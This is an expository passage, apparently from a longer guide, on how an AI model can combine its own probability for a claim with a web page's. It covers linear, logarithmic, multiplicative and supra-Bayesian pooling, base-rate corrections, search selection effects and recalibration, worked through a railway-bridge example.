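- With three answers, the equal-weight geometric averages are 0.346, 0.173 and 0.265. After rescaling, "before 1900" has a probability of 0.442.
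- With two answers, "before 1900" and "1900 or later", the geometric averages are 0.346 and 0.566. After rescaling, "before 1900" has a probability of 0.380.

The linear pool is 0.40 either way. The logarithmic pool changes because the parties disagree about how to split the later years. Geometric averages shrink when their inputs differ, so splitting "1900 or later" into two disputed periods reduces its total from 0.566 to 0.438. The split would make no difference if both parties used the same proportions. An assistant that uses logarithmic pooling should choose its list of answers before it sees the page's probabilities, because otherwise its choice could bias the result.

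### Multiplying the odds

The multiplicative pool gives each party a weight of one. When there are several possible answers, the assistant multiplies the parties' probabilities for each answer and rescales the results so they sum to one. For a yes/no claim, it multiplies the odds or, equivalently, adds the log-odds, which gives a probability of 0.903 in the running example.

In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) call this rule upco. They offer it as a shortcut for people who can't carry out a full Bayesian update, and show that it gives the same answer as Bayes' rule for certain beliefs about how others form their opinions. A main attraction is that the combined probability can be more extreme than any of the inputs, which they call synergy. For Christensen's two doctors, at 97% and 96%, the odds are about 32 and 24, which multiply to about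 776, or a probability above 99.8%. Easwaran and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because two doctors working separately are very unlikely to make the same mistake.

Upco also sensibly leaves the assistant's estimate unchanged when a source has no opinion. If the assistant is at 0.70 and the page is at 0.50, upco gives 0.70. The equal-weight linear and logarithmic pools both give about 0.60, as if the page's lack of an opinion were evidence against the claim.

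With several equally reliable sources, only the difference between the numbers for and against matters. If each juror is right 80% of the time, ten votes for a claim and none against support it exactly as strongly as 1,010 votes for and 1,000 against. This is correct if the jurors' errors are independent, though Easwaran and colleagues acknowledge that many people find it counterintuitive.

Upco can also preserve a shared judgement that two questions are unrelated. Bill and Sue disagreed about a coin and the weather, and pooling their estimates linearly made heads evidence against rain. If they instead apply upco to the four combinations of heads or tails with rain or no rain, heads gets a probability of 0.333, rain gets 0.609 and both together get 0.203, the product of the two. Easwaran and colleagues prove that upco preserves independence whenever both parties consider two whole questions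 unrelated and pool over all the combinations of answers. It may not preserve an accidental independence between particular answers.

Another argument for upco concerns how pooling affects related beliefs. Suppose a reader pools opinions about whether Candidate X will win, then adjusts their other expectations to match. The standard method for this adjustment is Jeffrey conditionalisation, which changes the probability of one claim but leaves all probabilities conditional on that claim or its negation unchanged. Pettigrew and Weisberg ask which pooling rules give the reader the same final beliefs after reading two columnists on different candidates, regardless of which comes first.

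In their example, the reader starts with the proportions in the first row below. One columnist gives X a probability of 0.8. Another gives a candidate called Y here a probability of 0.6.

| | Both win | Only X wins | Only Y wins | Neither wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's starting proportions | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Factors from the column on X | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Factors from the column on Y | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
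| Product, simplified | 18 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The reader ends with a probability of 22/29, or 0.759, that X will win. The order of the columns doesn't matter because the procedure only multiplies. If the reader instead uses the equal-weight logarithmic pool at each step, the probability is 0.622 if they read the column on X first and 0.630 if they read the column on Y first. This dependence on order doesn't contradict external Bayesianity, which is about evidence that every party receives.

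Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that upco is the only rule that always makes the order irrelevant and meets four further conditions:

- When the source is at 0.50, a higher own estimate leads to a higher result.
- Two estimates of 0.50 give 0.50.
- Small changes in the inputs don't cause sudden jumps in the result.
- Swapping the two parties' probabilities makes no difference.

They accept that the last condition is unsuitable when one party is more competent or better informed. They also assume that the result depends only on the two stated probabilities. This is a serious restriction for an assistant, which can't tell from those probabilities alone whether the sources share evidence. Order-independence doesn't solve this problem, because an assistant that reads ten copies of the same page and multiplies the odds each time will reach the same overconfident answer in any order.

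### Shared and private evidence

Dietrich and List favour geometric pooling when all parties have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it. They favour multiplicative pooling when each party's information is private, apart from some common background.

Their argument for multiplying relies on a condition called individualwise Bayesianity, which requires the result to be the same whether one party learns something before pooling or the group learns it afterwards. Suppose only the page's author has seen the photograph, which raises the page's figure from 0.20 to 0.50, while the assistant stays at 0.70. Multiplying the odds gives 0.70 whether the update on the photograph comes before or after pooling. The equal-weight logarithmic pool gives 0.604 if the update comes before pooling and 0.753 if it comes after. In the first case, the photograph doubles the pooled odds instead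 of quadrupling them, so the pool loses half of the photograph's evidence, measured in log-odds.

The multiplicative pool counts the photograph twice if both parties have already seen it. The assistant is then at 0.903 and the page at 0.50, and multiplying their odds gives 0.903. Counting the photograph once would give 0.70. Easwaran and colleagues have a similar example in which three people start at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. Multiplying their odds gives 0.90. If the two at 0.6 first update on each other's opinions, and the third person then applies upco to both, the result is 0.95, because the original opinions of those two count twice. Web pages that cite each other can create the same problem.

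*Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) supports multiplication for private evidence about objective chances, such as a coin's bias. It cites Franz Dietrich's 2010 result that upco effectively adds the other person's evidence to one's own. If two people each start with every possible bias equally likely, and one sees seven heads in ten tosses while the other sees eight heads in ten different tosses, multiplying their distributions over the bias gives the distribution of someone who saw fifteen heads in twenty. To do this, the assistant needs the whole distribution, not just a probability for the next toss.

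Even with private evidence, multiplying the odds is only correct as it stands if both parties started at even odds. Otherwise their common starting point, or base rate, counts twice. Dietrich and List correct for this by dividing it out once. For a yes/no claim and two parties,

pooled log-odds = own log-odds + source's log-odds − base-rate log-odds.

In the running example, a base rate of 0.60 lowers the result from 0.903 to 0.862, and a base rate of 0.30 raises it to 0.956. If the page's author started at 0.80 and learned nothing, the correction cancels the page's estimate and the assistant stays at 0.70. When the parties started from different probabilities, Dietrich and List suggest using the geometric pool of those probabilities as the common base rate, because they reflect different readings of the same background information.

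The correction also resolves a puzzle that Easwaran and colleagues describe. Someone has no idea when Bob's birthday is, and Alice says it is either April 8 or April 9, with equal probability. Applying simple upco to the yes/no claim that it is April 8 combines 1/365 with 0.50 and returns 1/365, as if Alice had said nothing. Dividing out the base rate of 1/365 gives the right answer, 0.50, and so does applying upco to all 365 days.

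Even with the base-rate correction, the result still depends on how the assistant divides the answers. In the bridge example, with a base rate of one third for each of the three periods, the corrected multiplicative pool gives "before 1900" a probability of 0.545 when the periods are kept separate and 0.429 when the two later ones are merged. Merging them discards the fact that the assistant and the page favour different later periods. If the assistant's evidence and the page's are independent given each of the three periods, keeping the periods separate gives the right probability.

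### Between averaging and multiplying

An assistant and a web page often share some but not all of their evidence. Dietrich and List note that neither rule is right when only some of the parties share a piece of information, or when their private evidence is correlated. A simple compromise is to choose a total weight between 1 and 2. In the running example, a total weight of 1 gives 0.753, 1.5 (0.75 for each party) gives 0.842, and 2 gives 0.903.

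Roche (2019), in *Composite Bayesian inference*, interprets the total weight this way for statistical models that combine several features of the data. Using weights that sum to one amounts to assuming that the features are as redundant as possible, so the predictions tend to be cautious. Giving each feature a weight of one treats them as independent and can lead to overconfidence. When there are no data on how much the features overlap, Roche recommends weights that sum to one. Engineers make a similarly cautious choice in covariance intersection, a method of combining measurements whose correlation is unknown.

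Being too cautious also worsens the assistant's score. If the correct probability is 0.903 and the assistant states 0.753, its excess Brier score is 0.022, the same as if it states 0.903 when the correct probability is 0.753. Under the logarithmic score, overconfidence is worse, with an expected extra penalty of 0.094, compared with 0.073 for excess caution. Stating 0.842 keeps the excess Brier score below 0.008 in both cases, so an intermediate weight is reasonable for an assistant that can't tell whether the evidence is shared.

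In general, the assistant should subtract the base rate's log-odds from each party's log-odds, take the weighted sum of the differences, and then add the base rate's log-odds back. The base rate cancels out only when the weights sum to one. Logarithmic pooling with such weights is therefore convenient for an assistant that doesn't know what the page's author believed at the start.

People who combine many forecasts use a version of the same idea, called extremising. They average the log-odds and multiply the result by a factor greater than one, which pushes the probability away from 0.50. With two forecasts and equal weights, the factor equals the total weight, so a factor of 1.5 again gives 0.842. The justification is that each forecaster has only part of the available evidence, so an average understates what they know together.

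The forecasts may share more evidence than the factor allows for. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman 2024) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people and a test that is ten times as likely to come back positive for people who have it as for people who don't. One positive result raises the probability of disease to about 1%. If a patient takes several tests and one test's false positives make another's more likely, treating the results as independent moves the probability too far. Five independent positive results would raise it to 99%, but if the last four repeated the first, it should stay at 1%.

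### Context-aware decoding

Some text-generation methods combine probabilities in the same form. Context-aware decoding, for example, makes a language model follow retrieved text more closely. At each step, the model computes one distribution for the next token with the retrieved page in the prompt and another without it. For a positive number α, such as 0.5, the method raises the first distribution to the power 1 + α and the second to the power −α, multiplies them and rescales the result. The exponents sum to one, so this is a logarithmic pool, but with a negative weight on the distribution computed without the page.

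A negative weight moves the result away from what the model would have written without the page. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and one has a probability of 0.80 without the page and 0.55 with it. With α at 0.5, its combined probability is 0.40, so the combination favours the other token even though both distributions favoured this one. Roche rules out negative weights for this reason. They can still be useful for making a model follow a page, which is a different aim from estimating how likely the page is to be right. The distribution with the page in the prompt also already mixes the page with what the model learned in training, so it doesn't represent the page alone.

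A next-token distribution covers possible continuations of a text, many of which can express the same claim, so it also differs from a credence, or degree of belief, about that claim. A model with a high credence that the bridge opened in 1894 might divide its next-token probability between "1894", "in" and "during" because the sentence could be phrased in several ways. It might also give "1894" a high probability only because it is quoting a page, even if its credence in that date is low. To apply a pooling rule to the claim, the assistant first needs a probability that the claim is true, regardless of how it words the answer.

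## Supra-Bayesian pooling: treating a claim as evidence

A supra-Bayesian assistant applies Bayes' rule to a page's statement as it would to an instrument reading. Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, presented the first theory of consulting experts that was wholly consistent with the Bayesian view of probability. Dennis Lindley and Simon French developed the approach further. Pennock and Wellman give Lindley's version in one line, which for a yes/no claim amounts to

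final odds = own odds × (probability of the reports if the claim is true ÷ probability of the reports if it is false).

The assistant assigns both probabilities itself, and they depend on what it already knows. If the same page was in its training data and its estimate of 0.70 already reflects it, the page is equally probable whether the claim is true or false, so the estimate should not change.

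### A flat assertion

Suppose a local history site states that the railway bridge opened before 1900. Based on the site's record, the assistant expects it to affirm 90% of true claims of this kind and 30% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.30 = 3, so the assistant's odds rise from 2.33 to 7 and its probability from 0.70 to 0.875.

If the site denies the claim instead, the ratio is 0.10/0.70, or one seventh, and the probability falls to 0.25. On an even mix of true and false claims, this site is right 80% of the time. A source that affirms 80% of truths and 20% of falsehoods is equally accurate on that mix, but its ratio is 4 when it affirms and one quarter when it denies. The history site's denials are stronger evidence than its affirmations because it seldom denies true claims.

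In any Bayesian update, the possible final estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the starting estimate. Before opening the page, the assistant expects an affirmation with probability 0.72 (0.70 × 0.90 plus 0.30 × 0.30). Its average final estimate is therefore 0.72 × 0.875 + 0.28 × 0.25 = 0.70, the same as its starting estimate. An assistant that becomes more confident when a page agrees with it, but doesn't move when a page disagrees, violates this rule.

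### Several possible answers

When a claim has several rivals, the assistant needs the probability of the report under each of them. Kawada and Kellis call an agent that updates correctly in this situation the rational receiver. As in the calculator example, let r be the source's reliability and e the share of its errors that would fall on the proposed answer if a particular rival were true. The log-odds of the proposed answer against that rival then rise by

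ln(r/(1 − r)) − ln(e).

Suppose the bridge opened in 1894, 1904 or 1911, and a page that is right 80% of the time gives 1894. Authors often misread 1904 as 1894 in the handwritten register, so 90% of errors would give 1894 if the bridge opened in 1904, compared with only 10% if it opened in 1911.

| Opening year | Own estimate | Probability that the page gives 1894 | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
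| 1894 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.936 |
| 1904 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.060 |
| 1911 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.003 |

The page changes the odds between 1904 and 1911 from 2:1 to 18:1, even though it mentions neither. If the errors were spread evenly, the odds would stay at 2:1. Kawada and Kellis point out that a single number for trust in the source is enough in that special case.

The assistant's own odds already include how probable it found the proposed answer, so the formula has no separate term for this. A rational receiver therefore has a prior slope of exactly one, meaning that a one-unit rise in its initial log-odds raises its final log-odds by one unit. An assistant that finds a report more convincing because it already favored the answer counts its own view twice. The models that Kawada and Kellis tested erred in the other direction, with slopes below one.

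Reducing three answers to a yes/no question about one of them hides how probability is divided between the other two. *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* shows that the likelihood ratio for one answer against all the others combined depends on the prior probability of each of the others. If the assistant had given 0.10 to 1904 and 0.20 to 1911, its estimate for 1894 would still have been 0.70, but the same page would have raised it to 0.962 instead of 0.936.

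### A source that reports a probability

When a page gives a claim a probability of 0.80, the strength of that evidence depends on how much more often its author gives that figure to true claims than to false ones. *Coherent Combination of Experts' Opinions* (Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera, 1995) addresses this by defining an expert as someone who shares the decision maker's starting view but has learned more. A decision maker with no evidence of their own would adopt such an expert's figure, while one who has evidence can count themselves as another expert.

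For an assistant and a page's author who both started from the base rate, the derivation has three steps.

1. With no other evidence, the assistant would move from the base rate to 0.80 on reading the page. The likelihood ratio of the report is therefore the odds at 0.80 divided by the odds at the base rate.
2. The assistant's own evidence moved it from the base rate to 0.70. The likelihood ratio of that evidence is the odds at 0.70 divided by the odds at the base rate.
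3. If the report and the assistant's evidence are conditionally independent, the assistant multiplies the base-rate odds by both ratios. One of the two divisions by the base-rate odds cancels and the other remains.

In log-odds, this gives

final log-odds = own log-odds + reported log-odds − base-rate log-odds.

Dietrich and List obtained this formula by correcting the multiplicative pool. *Mixing Expert Opinion* (Weatherson 2021) derives it much as this section does, from the assumption that a person would defer to either expert alone. In the running example, the same two numbers can support very different conclusions.

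| Base rate | What the estimates of 0.70 and 0.80 reflect | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Both parties have evidence for the claim | 0.903 |
| 0.70 | The assistant has no evidence beyond the base rate | 0.800 |
| 0.80 | The page's author has no evidence beyond the base rate | 0.700 |
| 0.90 | Both parties have evidence against the claim | 0.509 |

The case in the second row may be common for language models. A model with no information about this particular bridge might still answer 0.70 because about 70% of the country's railway bridges opened before 1900. The page's author presumably knew this base rate, so the assistant should adopt the page's figure. One way to check is to ask the model the same question about an unnamed railway bridge in the same country. If it again answers 0.70, its original estimate probably contains no information specific to the named bridge.

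Dawid and colleagues describe an insurer with the same problem. Its tables show that 11% of 42-year-olds and 18% of travelling salesmen have a motor accident each year, and it needs a figure for a 42-year-old travelling salesman. If age and occupation are conditionally independent given whether a driver has an accident, the answer also depends on the accident rate among all drivers. If that rate is 10%, his age and occupation both raise the estimate, and the answer is 19.6%. If it is 15%, his age lowers the estimate, and the answer is 13.3%.

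Page authors do not always take full account of the base rate. *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (2024) models forecasters who include only a fraction of the base rate's log-odds in their estimates. The assistant should then subtract only that fraction. With a base rate of 0.70, the final probability is 0.80 if the page's author took full account of it, 0.859 if the author gave it half its proper weight, and 0.903 if the author ignored it and looked only at documents about this bridge.

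### When the simpler rules follow

The multiplicative pool is the base-rate formula with a base rate of 0.50. *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating* (Genest and Schervish, 1985) derives a similar product formula for conditionally independent experts. Neyman shows that if the parties' evidence consists of normally distributed signals, the Bayesian answer is a weighted sum of log-odds. In the version that Dawid and colleagues work out, the weights depend on how correlated the signals are. According to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021), if log-odds measure how much evidence each party has, the logarithmic pool averages the evidence, whereas the multiplicative pool adds it up.

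Adding the log odds of two estimates can give the wrong answer even when they rest on separate evidence. Suppose the claim is that a coin will land heads on its next toss, and the assistant and the page's author both started by treating every possible bias as equally likely. The assistant has seen six heads in eight tosses and estimates 0.70, while the author has seen seven heads in eight other tosses and estimates 0.80. Adding their log odds gives 0.903, but someone who had seen all sixteen tosses would estimate 14/18, or 0.778. The first figure is too high because the two samples are not conditionally independent. Both depend on the coin's bias, and a single toss reveals little about that bias, so one sample still helps to predict the other even when the result of the next toss is known.

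Dawid and colleagues use a model of this kind, which they credit to Mark Schervish, to show how a linear rule can be exactly right. Here the two estimates get weights of 5/9 each and the shared starting probability of 0.50 gets −1/9. They also prove that a linear rule for two such experts can't give positive weight to both experts and the starting probability at once. If it gives the starting probability no weight, at least one expert must be redundant. The coin example shows why an assistant should be careful with estimates that are really frequencies. If 0.70 and 0.80 both come from samples of similar bridges, a result near 0.778 makes more sense than 0.903.

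#### The Genest–Schervish linear rule

Genest and Schervish also found a linear rule for a decision maker who can specify very little. The decision maker states only their own probability and the average figure they expect the expert to report. As Masuda and Irie (2024), in *On the Proofs of the Predictive Synthesis Formula*, explain, the update must then have the form

final probability = own estimate + λ × (report − expected report),

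where λ is a constant that sets how strongly the decision maker responds. The rule has to be a straight line because the possible final estimates must average to the decision maker's own estimate. The decision maker knows only the mean of the reports, so this has to hold for every distribution with that mean, and only a straight line guarantees it.

If the assistant's own estimate is 0.70, λ is 0.5 and the page reports 0.80, the result depends on what the assistant expected:

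- If it expected 0.70, it moves to 0.75.
- If it expected 0.60, it moves to 0.80.
- If it expected 0.90, it moves down to 0.65.

The first case is the ordinary equal-weight linear pool. Romeijn shows that an agent who pools linearly in the ordinary way must expect the other party's report to equal, on average, the agent's own estimate. The last case fits a promotional site that gives nearly every such claim a probability of 0.90, so a report of 0.80 is a sign of doubt.

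The constant λ has an upper limit because the result must stay between 0 and 1 even if the page reports complete certainty. With an expected report of 0.60, that limit is 0.75, which gives a final probability of 0.85. Unlike a weighted average, this linear rule can therefore give a probability above both estimates.

Masuda and Irie describe an equivalent version by West and Crosse that may be easier to use. The assistant estimates what probability it would give the claim if the page reported a probability of 1, and what it would give if the page reported 0. If its answers are 0.90 and 0.30 and the page reports 0.80, the assistant's new probability is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.78.

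#### Geometric pooling with full distributions

Geometric pooling also agrees exactly with Bayes' rule in one setting. In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart (2020) consider agents who start from the same probabilities and each learn something true that rules out some possibilities. Each agent then reveals their full probability distribution, and all of them know what kinds of information the others could have received. Baccelli and Stewart prove that, under these assumptions, geometric pooling is the only pooling rule that always gives the Bayesian answer. Linear pooling gives it only when all the agents have the same information.

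In one example, there are four equally likely possibilities. One agent learns that the fourth is false, and the other learns that only the first and fourth remain. The agents then give probabilities of 2/3 and 1/2 to the claim that either the first or the third is true. Their combined information shows that the first must be true, so the claim is certain.

The geometric pool of the full distributions gives this claim a probability of 1, because it assigns zero to every possibility that any agent has ruled out. The equal-weight linear pool gives 0.583. The geometric pool is the same for any nonzero weights that sum to one, because the agents' probabilities for the surviving possibilities are always in the same proportions.

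This theorem gives little support to averaging the log-odds of 0.70 and 0.80. If the agents revealed only their probabilities for the claim, 2/3 and 1/2, the equal-weight logarithmic pool would be 0.586. If the only possibilities are that the claim is true or false, an agent who learns by elimination either stays at the shared starting probability or becomes certain, so estimates of 0.70 and 0.80 could not both arise. The theorem is most useful when each page rules out some candidates from a longer list, such as possible opening years.

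### Reports that change trust in their source

*Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, includes a simple model of how trust in a source should change when it makes an absurd claim, such as the colleague's denial that 2 + 2 = 4. The source is either reliable and affirms only true claims, or unreliable and affirms claims at random. The assistant is unsure which, so each report changes both its belief in the claim and its trust in the source.

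Suppose the assistant gives a page a 0.60 chance of being reliable, and an unreliable page affirms half of all claims whether or not they are true. The page might state that the bridge opened before 1900 or that the chief engineer was twelve years old.

| Claim on the page | Own estimate | Final probability of the claim | Final trust in the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened before 1900 | 0.70 | 0.903 | 0.677 |
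| The engineer was twelve years old | 0.02 | 0.075 | 0.057 |

The strange claim becomes slightly more probable, but the main effect is to lower the assistant's trust in the page. If the same page then states that the bridge opened before 1900, the assistant should raise its probability for that claim only from 0.70 to 0.723. In Erik Olsson's simulations of social networks, agents similarly revise both their trust in a source and their belief in what it reports.

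*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) makes a similar point against linear pooling. Mr. X wants to know whether Richard Nixon's legal residence is New Jersey or California, so he phones two political science professors he has never met. Because he suspects that many professors are eccentric, he also asks whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial, and he will ignore the view about the residence of any professor who gives this a positive probability. In the example, one professor should get all the weight and the other none. But eventwise independence, one of the axioms behind the linear pool, requires X to pool only the two opinions about the residence, so he can't use the answers about extraterrestrials to tell which professor to ignore.

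Updating trust in this way can also mislead an assistant whose own estimate is wrong. An accurate news report of an unexpected event that happened after the model's training ended may look as implausible as the twelve-year-old engineer. The assistant would then distrust everything else on the page. It should lower its trust only on topics where it has good reason to be confident in its own estimate. For recent events, it should make its initial estimate less extreme to allow for what may have changed.

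### How the assistant came to see the page

The likelihood ratio also depends on how the page was selected. Baccelli and Stewart discuss the principle of total evidence, which requires an agent to update on everything it has learned. For an assistant, that includes which query returned the page.

Suppose a user searches for "proof that the bridge is Victorian", and the search engine returns a page that affirms the claim if any relevant page does. Like the history site, each relevant page independently affirms 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. If the assistant had picked one page at random and it affirmed the claim, the probability would rise to 0.875. But with three relevant pages, the chance that at least one affirms the claim is 0.999 if the claim is true and 0.657 if it is false. The ratio is only 1.52, so the probability rises to 0.780. With ten relevant pages, it rises to only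 0.706, because the search would nearly always find support even for a false claim.

If none of the three pages affirms the claim, the probability drops below 0.01, so an assistant that ignores failed searches discards some of its strongest evidence. It can also avoid part of the problem by using a neutral query, such as "bridge opening date".

Ranking can weaken a page's evidence in a similar way. Suppose a search engine draws on a large collection of such pages and is three times as likely to show one that affirms the claim as one that denies it, perhaps because readers prefer old bridges. The page it shows will affirm the claim with probability 0.964 if the claim is true and 0.563 if it is false. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.71, so the assistant should raise its estimate to 0.80 instead of 0.875.

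An author's interests also affect how much a claim should change the assistant's estimate. Suppose a hotel would advertise the bridge beside it as Victorian with probability 0.95 if the bridge is Victorian and 0.80 if it isn't. The advertisement then raises the assistant's probability only from 0.70 to 0.735. If the hotel's site instead admits that the bridge is more recent, the likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.20 and the probability falls to 0.368. The admission is much stronger evidence than the advertisement because it goes against the hotel's interests.

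The text on the page could be identical in all these cases. A weight based only on the website would not account for the difference, because the same site can provide good evidence after a neutral query and almost none after a leading one.

### The objection that nobody has the necessary model

The usual objection to the supra-Bayesian approach is that nobody can supply a probability for every combination of reports. If ten pages each give a probability in steps of 0.1, there are nearly 26 billion combinations, and the assistant needs two probabilities for each.

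The difficulty remains even when each source is known to be calibrated. Morris later proposed axioms that led to a multiplicative rule and avoided a complicated likelihood function. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* objects that his rule leaves out the decision maker's beliefs about how their own assessment depends on the expert's. Calibrating the expert properly requires assessing the likelihood function that Morris wanted to avoid.

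Suppose an agent knows that two experts are each calibrated and how often every pair of their reports occurs. Dawid and colleagues show that if the reports vary continuously, there is always a model consistent with this knowledge in which each pair of reports determines whether the claim is true. The agent therefore also needs to know how the pairs of reports relate to the truth.

The standard Bayesian model of deference gives an agent prior probabilities that make it adopt an expert's opinion. Roussos (2020) argues that this model faces problems when the agent is not ideally rational, and develops an alternative inspired by Jeffrey conditionalisation. Language models are not ideally rational, since rewording a question can change their estimates.

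#### Partial models

One reply is that the assistant need not specify the whole model. Early supra-Bayesian work mostly assumed that the errors in experts' central estimates followed a joint normal distribution (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022, *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*). The decision maker then needed the sizes and correlations of the errors instead of a probability for every combination of errors.

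The Genest–Schervish rule requires even less, and statisticians have extended it into a method called Bayesian predictive synthesis. In *Bayesian Predictive Synthesis with Outcome-Dependent Pools* (2018), the decision maker supplies two functions. One describes the forecasts they expect, and the other describes what they would believe if each source were certain of a particular value. *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Time Series Forecasting* (2016) shows how these functions can account for a source's miscalibration, past biases and dependence on other sources.

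Masuda and Irie list applications of the method to inflation, oil prices and public health. The method is still being developed, and *Outcome-dependent density combination by mixture Bayesian predictive synthesis* (2026) applies it to an expert's forecasts for theatre programmes, using weights that vary with the outcome.

A partial model can still leave out dependence between sources, which may matter most. Masuda and Irie prove that, in the version that uses only expected reports, each source's coefficient stays the same when the decision maker adds or removes other sources. Suppose the assistant starts at 0.70, expects two pages to report 0.70 on average, and uses a λ of 0.5 for each. If both report 0.80, it moves to 0.75 after the first and 0.80 after the second, even if the second is a copy of the first. To treat copies differently, the assistant has to include information about dependence.

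#### Worst-case and approximate rules

Another reply is robust aggregation, which means using a rule that performs acceptably under every plausible model. Suppose the assistant believes that its evidence and the page's are conditionally independent but knows only that the base rate is between 0.50 and 0.70. The correct answer is then between 0.80 and 0.903. If the assistant states the midpoint, 0.852, its excess Brier score stays below 0.003 wherever the base rate falls in its range.

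The guarantee is much weaker when the assistant knows less. If the base rate could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.90, the correct answer is between 0.509 and 0.903. The midpoint, 0.706, is almost the same as the assistant's own estimate, and its excess Brier score could reach 0.039. Worst-case reasoning therefore works best after the assistant has ruled out the more extreme possibilities.

Weatherson answers the objection with an approximation for partly shared evidence. The person guesses what proportion of the experts' evidence is independent and uses that proportion to mix the multiplicative pool with the geometric one. In the running example, with a base rate of 0.50 and half the evidence independent, the result is 0.828, halfway between the geometric pool's 0.753 and the multiplicative pool's 0.903. Weatherson compared the approximation with exact Bayesian calculations for experts who inspect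 overlapping sets of marbles and found them very close. With real sources, though, the person still has to guess how much evidence they share.

#### A standard for judging simpler rules

Supra-Bayesian reasoning is also useful when the assistant can't fully carry it out. Baccelli and Stewart treat it as the gold standard for learning from other people and judge pooling rules by whether they reach the same answer. Romeijn similarly suggests that someone can justify linear pooling as a shortcut by writing down the likelihoods it implies and checking whether they fit the situation.

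When a page reports a probability of 1, equal weighting moves the assistant from 0.70 to 0.85, which by Romeijn's formulas implies a likelihood ratio of only 2.43. That may be reasonable for an unfamiliar website. But an official register that affirms 99% of true opening dates and 1% of false ones has a likelihood ratio of 99, which would take the assistant above 0.995. The assistant doesn't need a joint model of every source on the web to see that equal weighting is badly wrong for the register.

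## Weights from reliability and calibration

An assistant needs to know something about each source's track record to give an official register more weight than an unfamiliar website. Calibration alone is not enough to set the weights, because a calibrated source can still be useless.

### Calibration and informativeness

If 70% of a country's railway bridges opened before 1900, a website that gives every bridge a 0.70 probability of having opened before then is perfectly calibrated, but an assistant that knows the base rate learns nothing from it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore measures discrimination as well as calibration. A model discriminates well if it gives its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

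The Brier score reflects both properties. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) separates them with a formula that Murphy published in 1973:

average Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

- Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often claims with those probabilities turn out true. It is zero for a calibrated source.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the base rate. It is zero for a source that always states the base rate.
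- Uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, so it depends only on the questions.

Here are three websites that cover the same bridges.

| Website | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gives every bridge 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B gives 0.90 to three quarters of the bridges and 0.10 to the rest, and is calibrated | 0 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| C gives 0.60 where B gives 0.90, and 0.40 where B gives 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

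Site C is badly calibrated but much more useful than site A. An assistant that knows C's record can treat C's 0.60 as 0.90 and its 0.40 as 0.10, which makes C as useful as B.

Language models can resemble site C. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. Of these, 87 were clearly stated and still open. The model's average stated probability of success was 0.617, but it solved only nine of the 87, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by answering 0.50 every time.

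The stated probabilities still helped to distinguish the problems the model solved from those it didn't. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave a probability of at least 0.75, and 5 of the other 70.

### When to adopt the source's figure

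An assistant should replace its own estimate with a source's figure if the source has already considered everything the assistant knows and judged it well. Overall calibration does not guarantee this. Suppose a calibrated site gives each of 100 bridges a 0.80 probability of having opened before 1900, and 80 of them did. Forty of the 100 are on branch lines, and only 24 of those 40 opened before 1900. If the assistant knows that its bridge is on a branch line and the site ignored this, the right probability is 0.60. The assistant can adopt the site's 0.80 only if the site is also calibrated on each group of bridges that the assistant can tell apart.

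The philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes two kinds of expert. People defer to a database expert because the expert has more information, and to an analyst expert because the expert is better at judging what the evidence supports. The official register is a database expert if everything the model knows about the bridge came from documents based on the register. A statistical tool is an analyst expert, so the assistant should give the tool all its own evidence and then adopt the result. If the tool received only part of that evidence, the assistant should still take the rest into account.

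### Recalibrating before pooling

When a source's figures are informative but badly calibrated, the assistant can correct them before it pools. It needs past claims for which it knows both the stated probability and the truth. It can then group the claims by stated probability and use the observed frequency in each group. Alternatively, it can fit a curve such as

corrected log-odds = a + b × stated log-odds,

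where a shifts every estimate up or down and b makes the estimates more or less extreme. The model's own estimates and each type of source need separate corrections.

Suppose the model assigns the bridge claim a probability of 0.90, but only 70% of its past claims at about 0.90 were true. A local history forum gives the claim 0.95, but only 80% of the forum's past claims at that level were true. Correcting for these past accuracy rates gives the estimates of 0.70 and 0.80 used in the running example.

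| Rule | With the stated figures | With the corrected figures |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight linear pool | 0.925 | 0.750 |
| Equal-weight logarithmic pool | 0.929 | 0.753 |
| Multiplicative pool | 0.994 | 0.903 |

The multiplicative result of 0.903 also assumes a base rate of 0.50. If 75% of the claims in the forum's record were true, correcting for the base rate lowers the result to 0.757.

Short records make the correction unreliable. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, the model gave eight problems a probability between 0.80 and 0.89 and solved three of them. It gave only one problem a probability of 0.90 and failed to solve it. Grouping would therefore correct 0.90 to zero, which a single failure doesn't justify.

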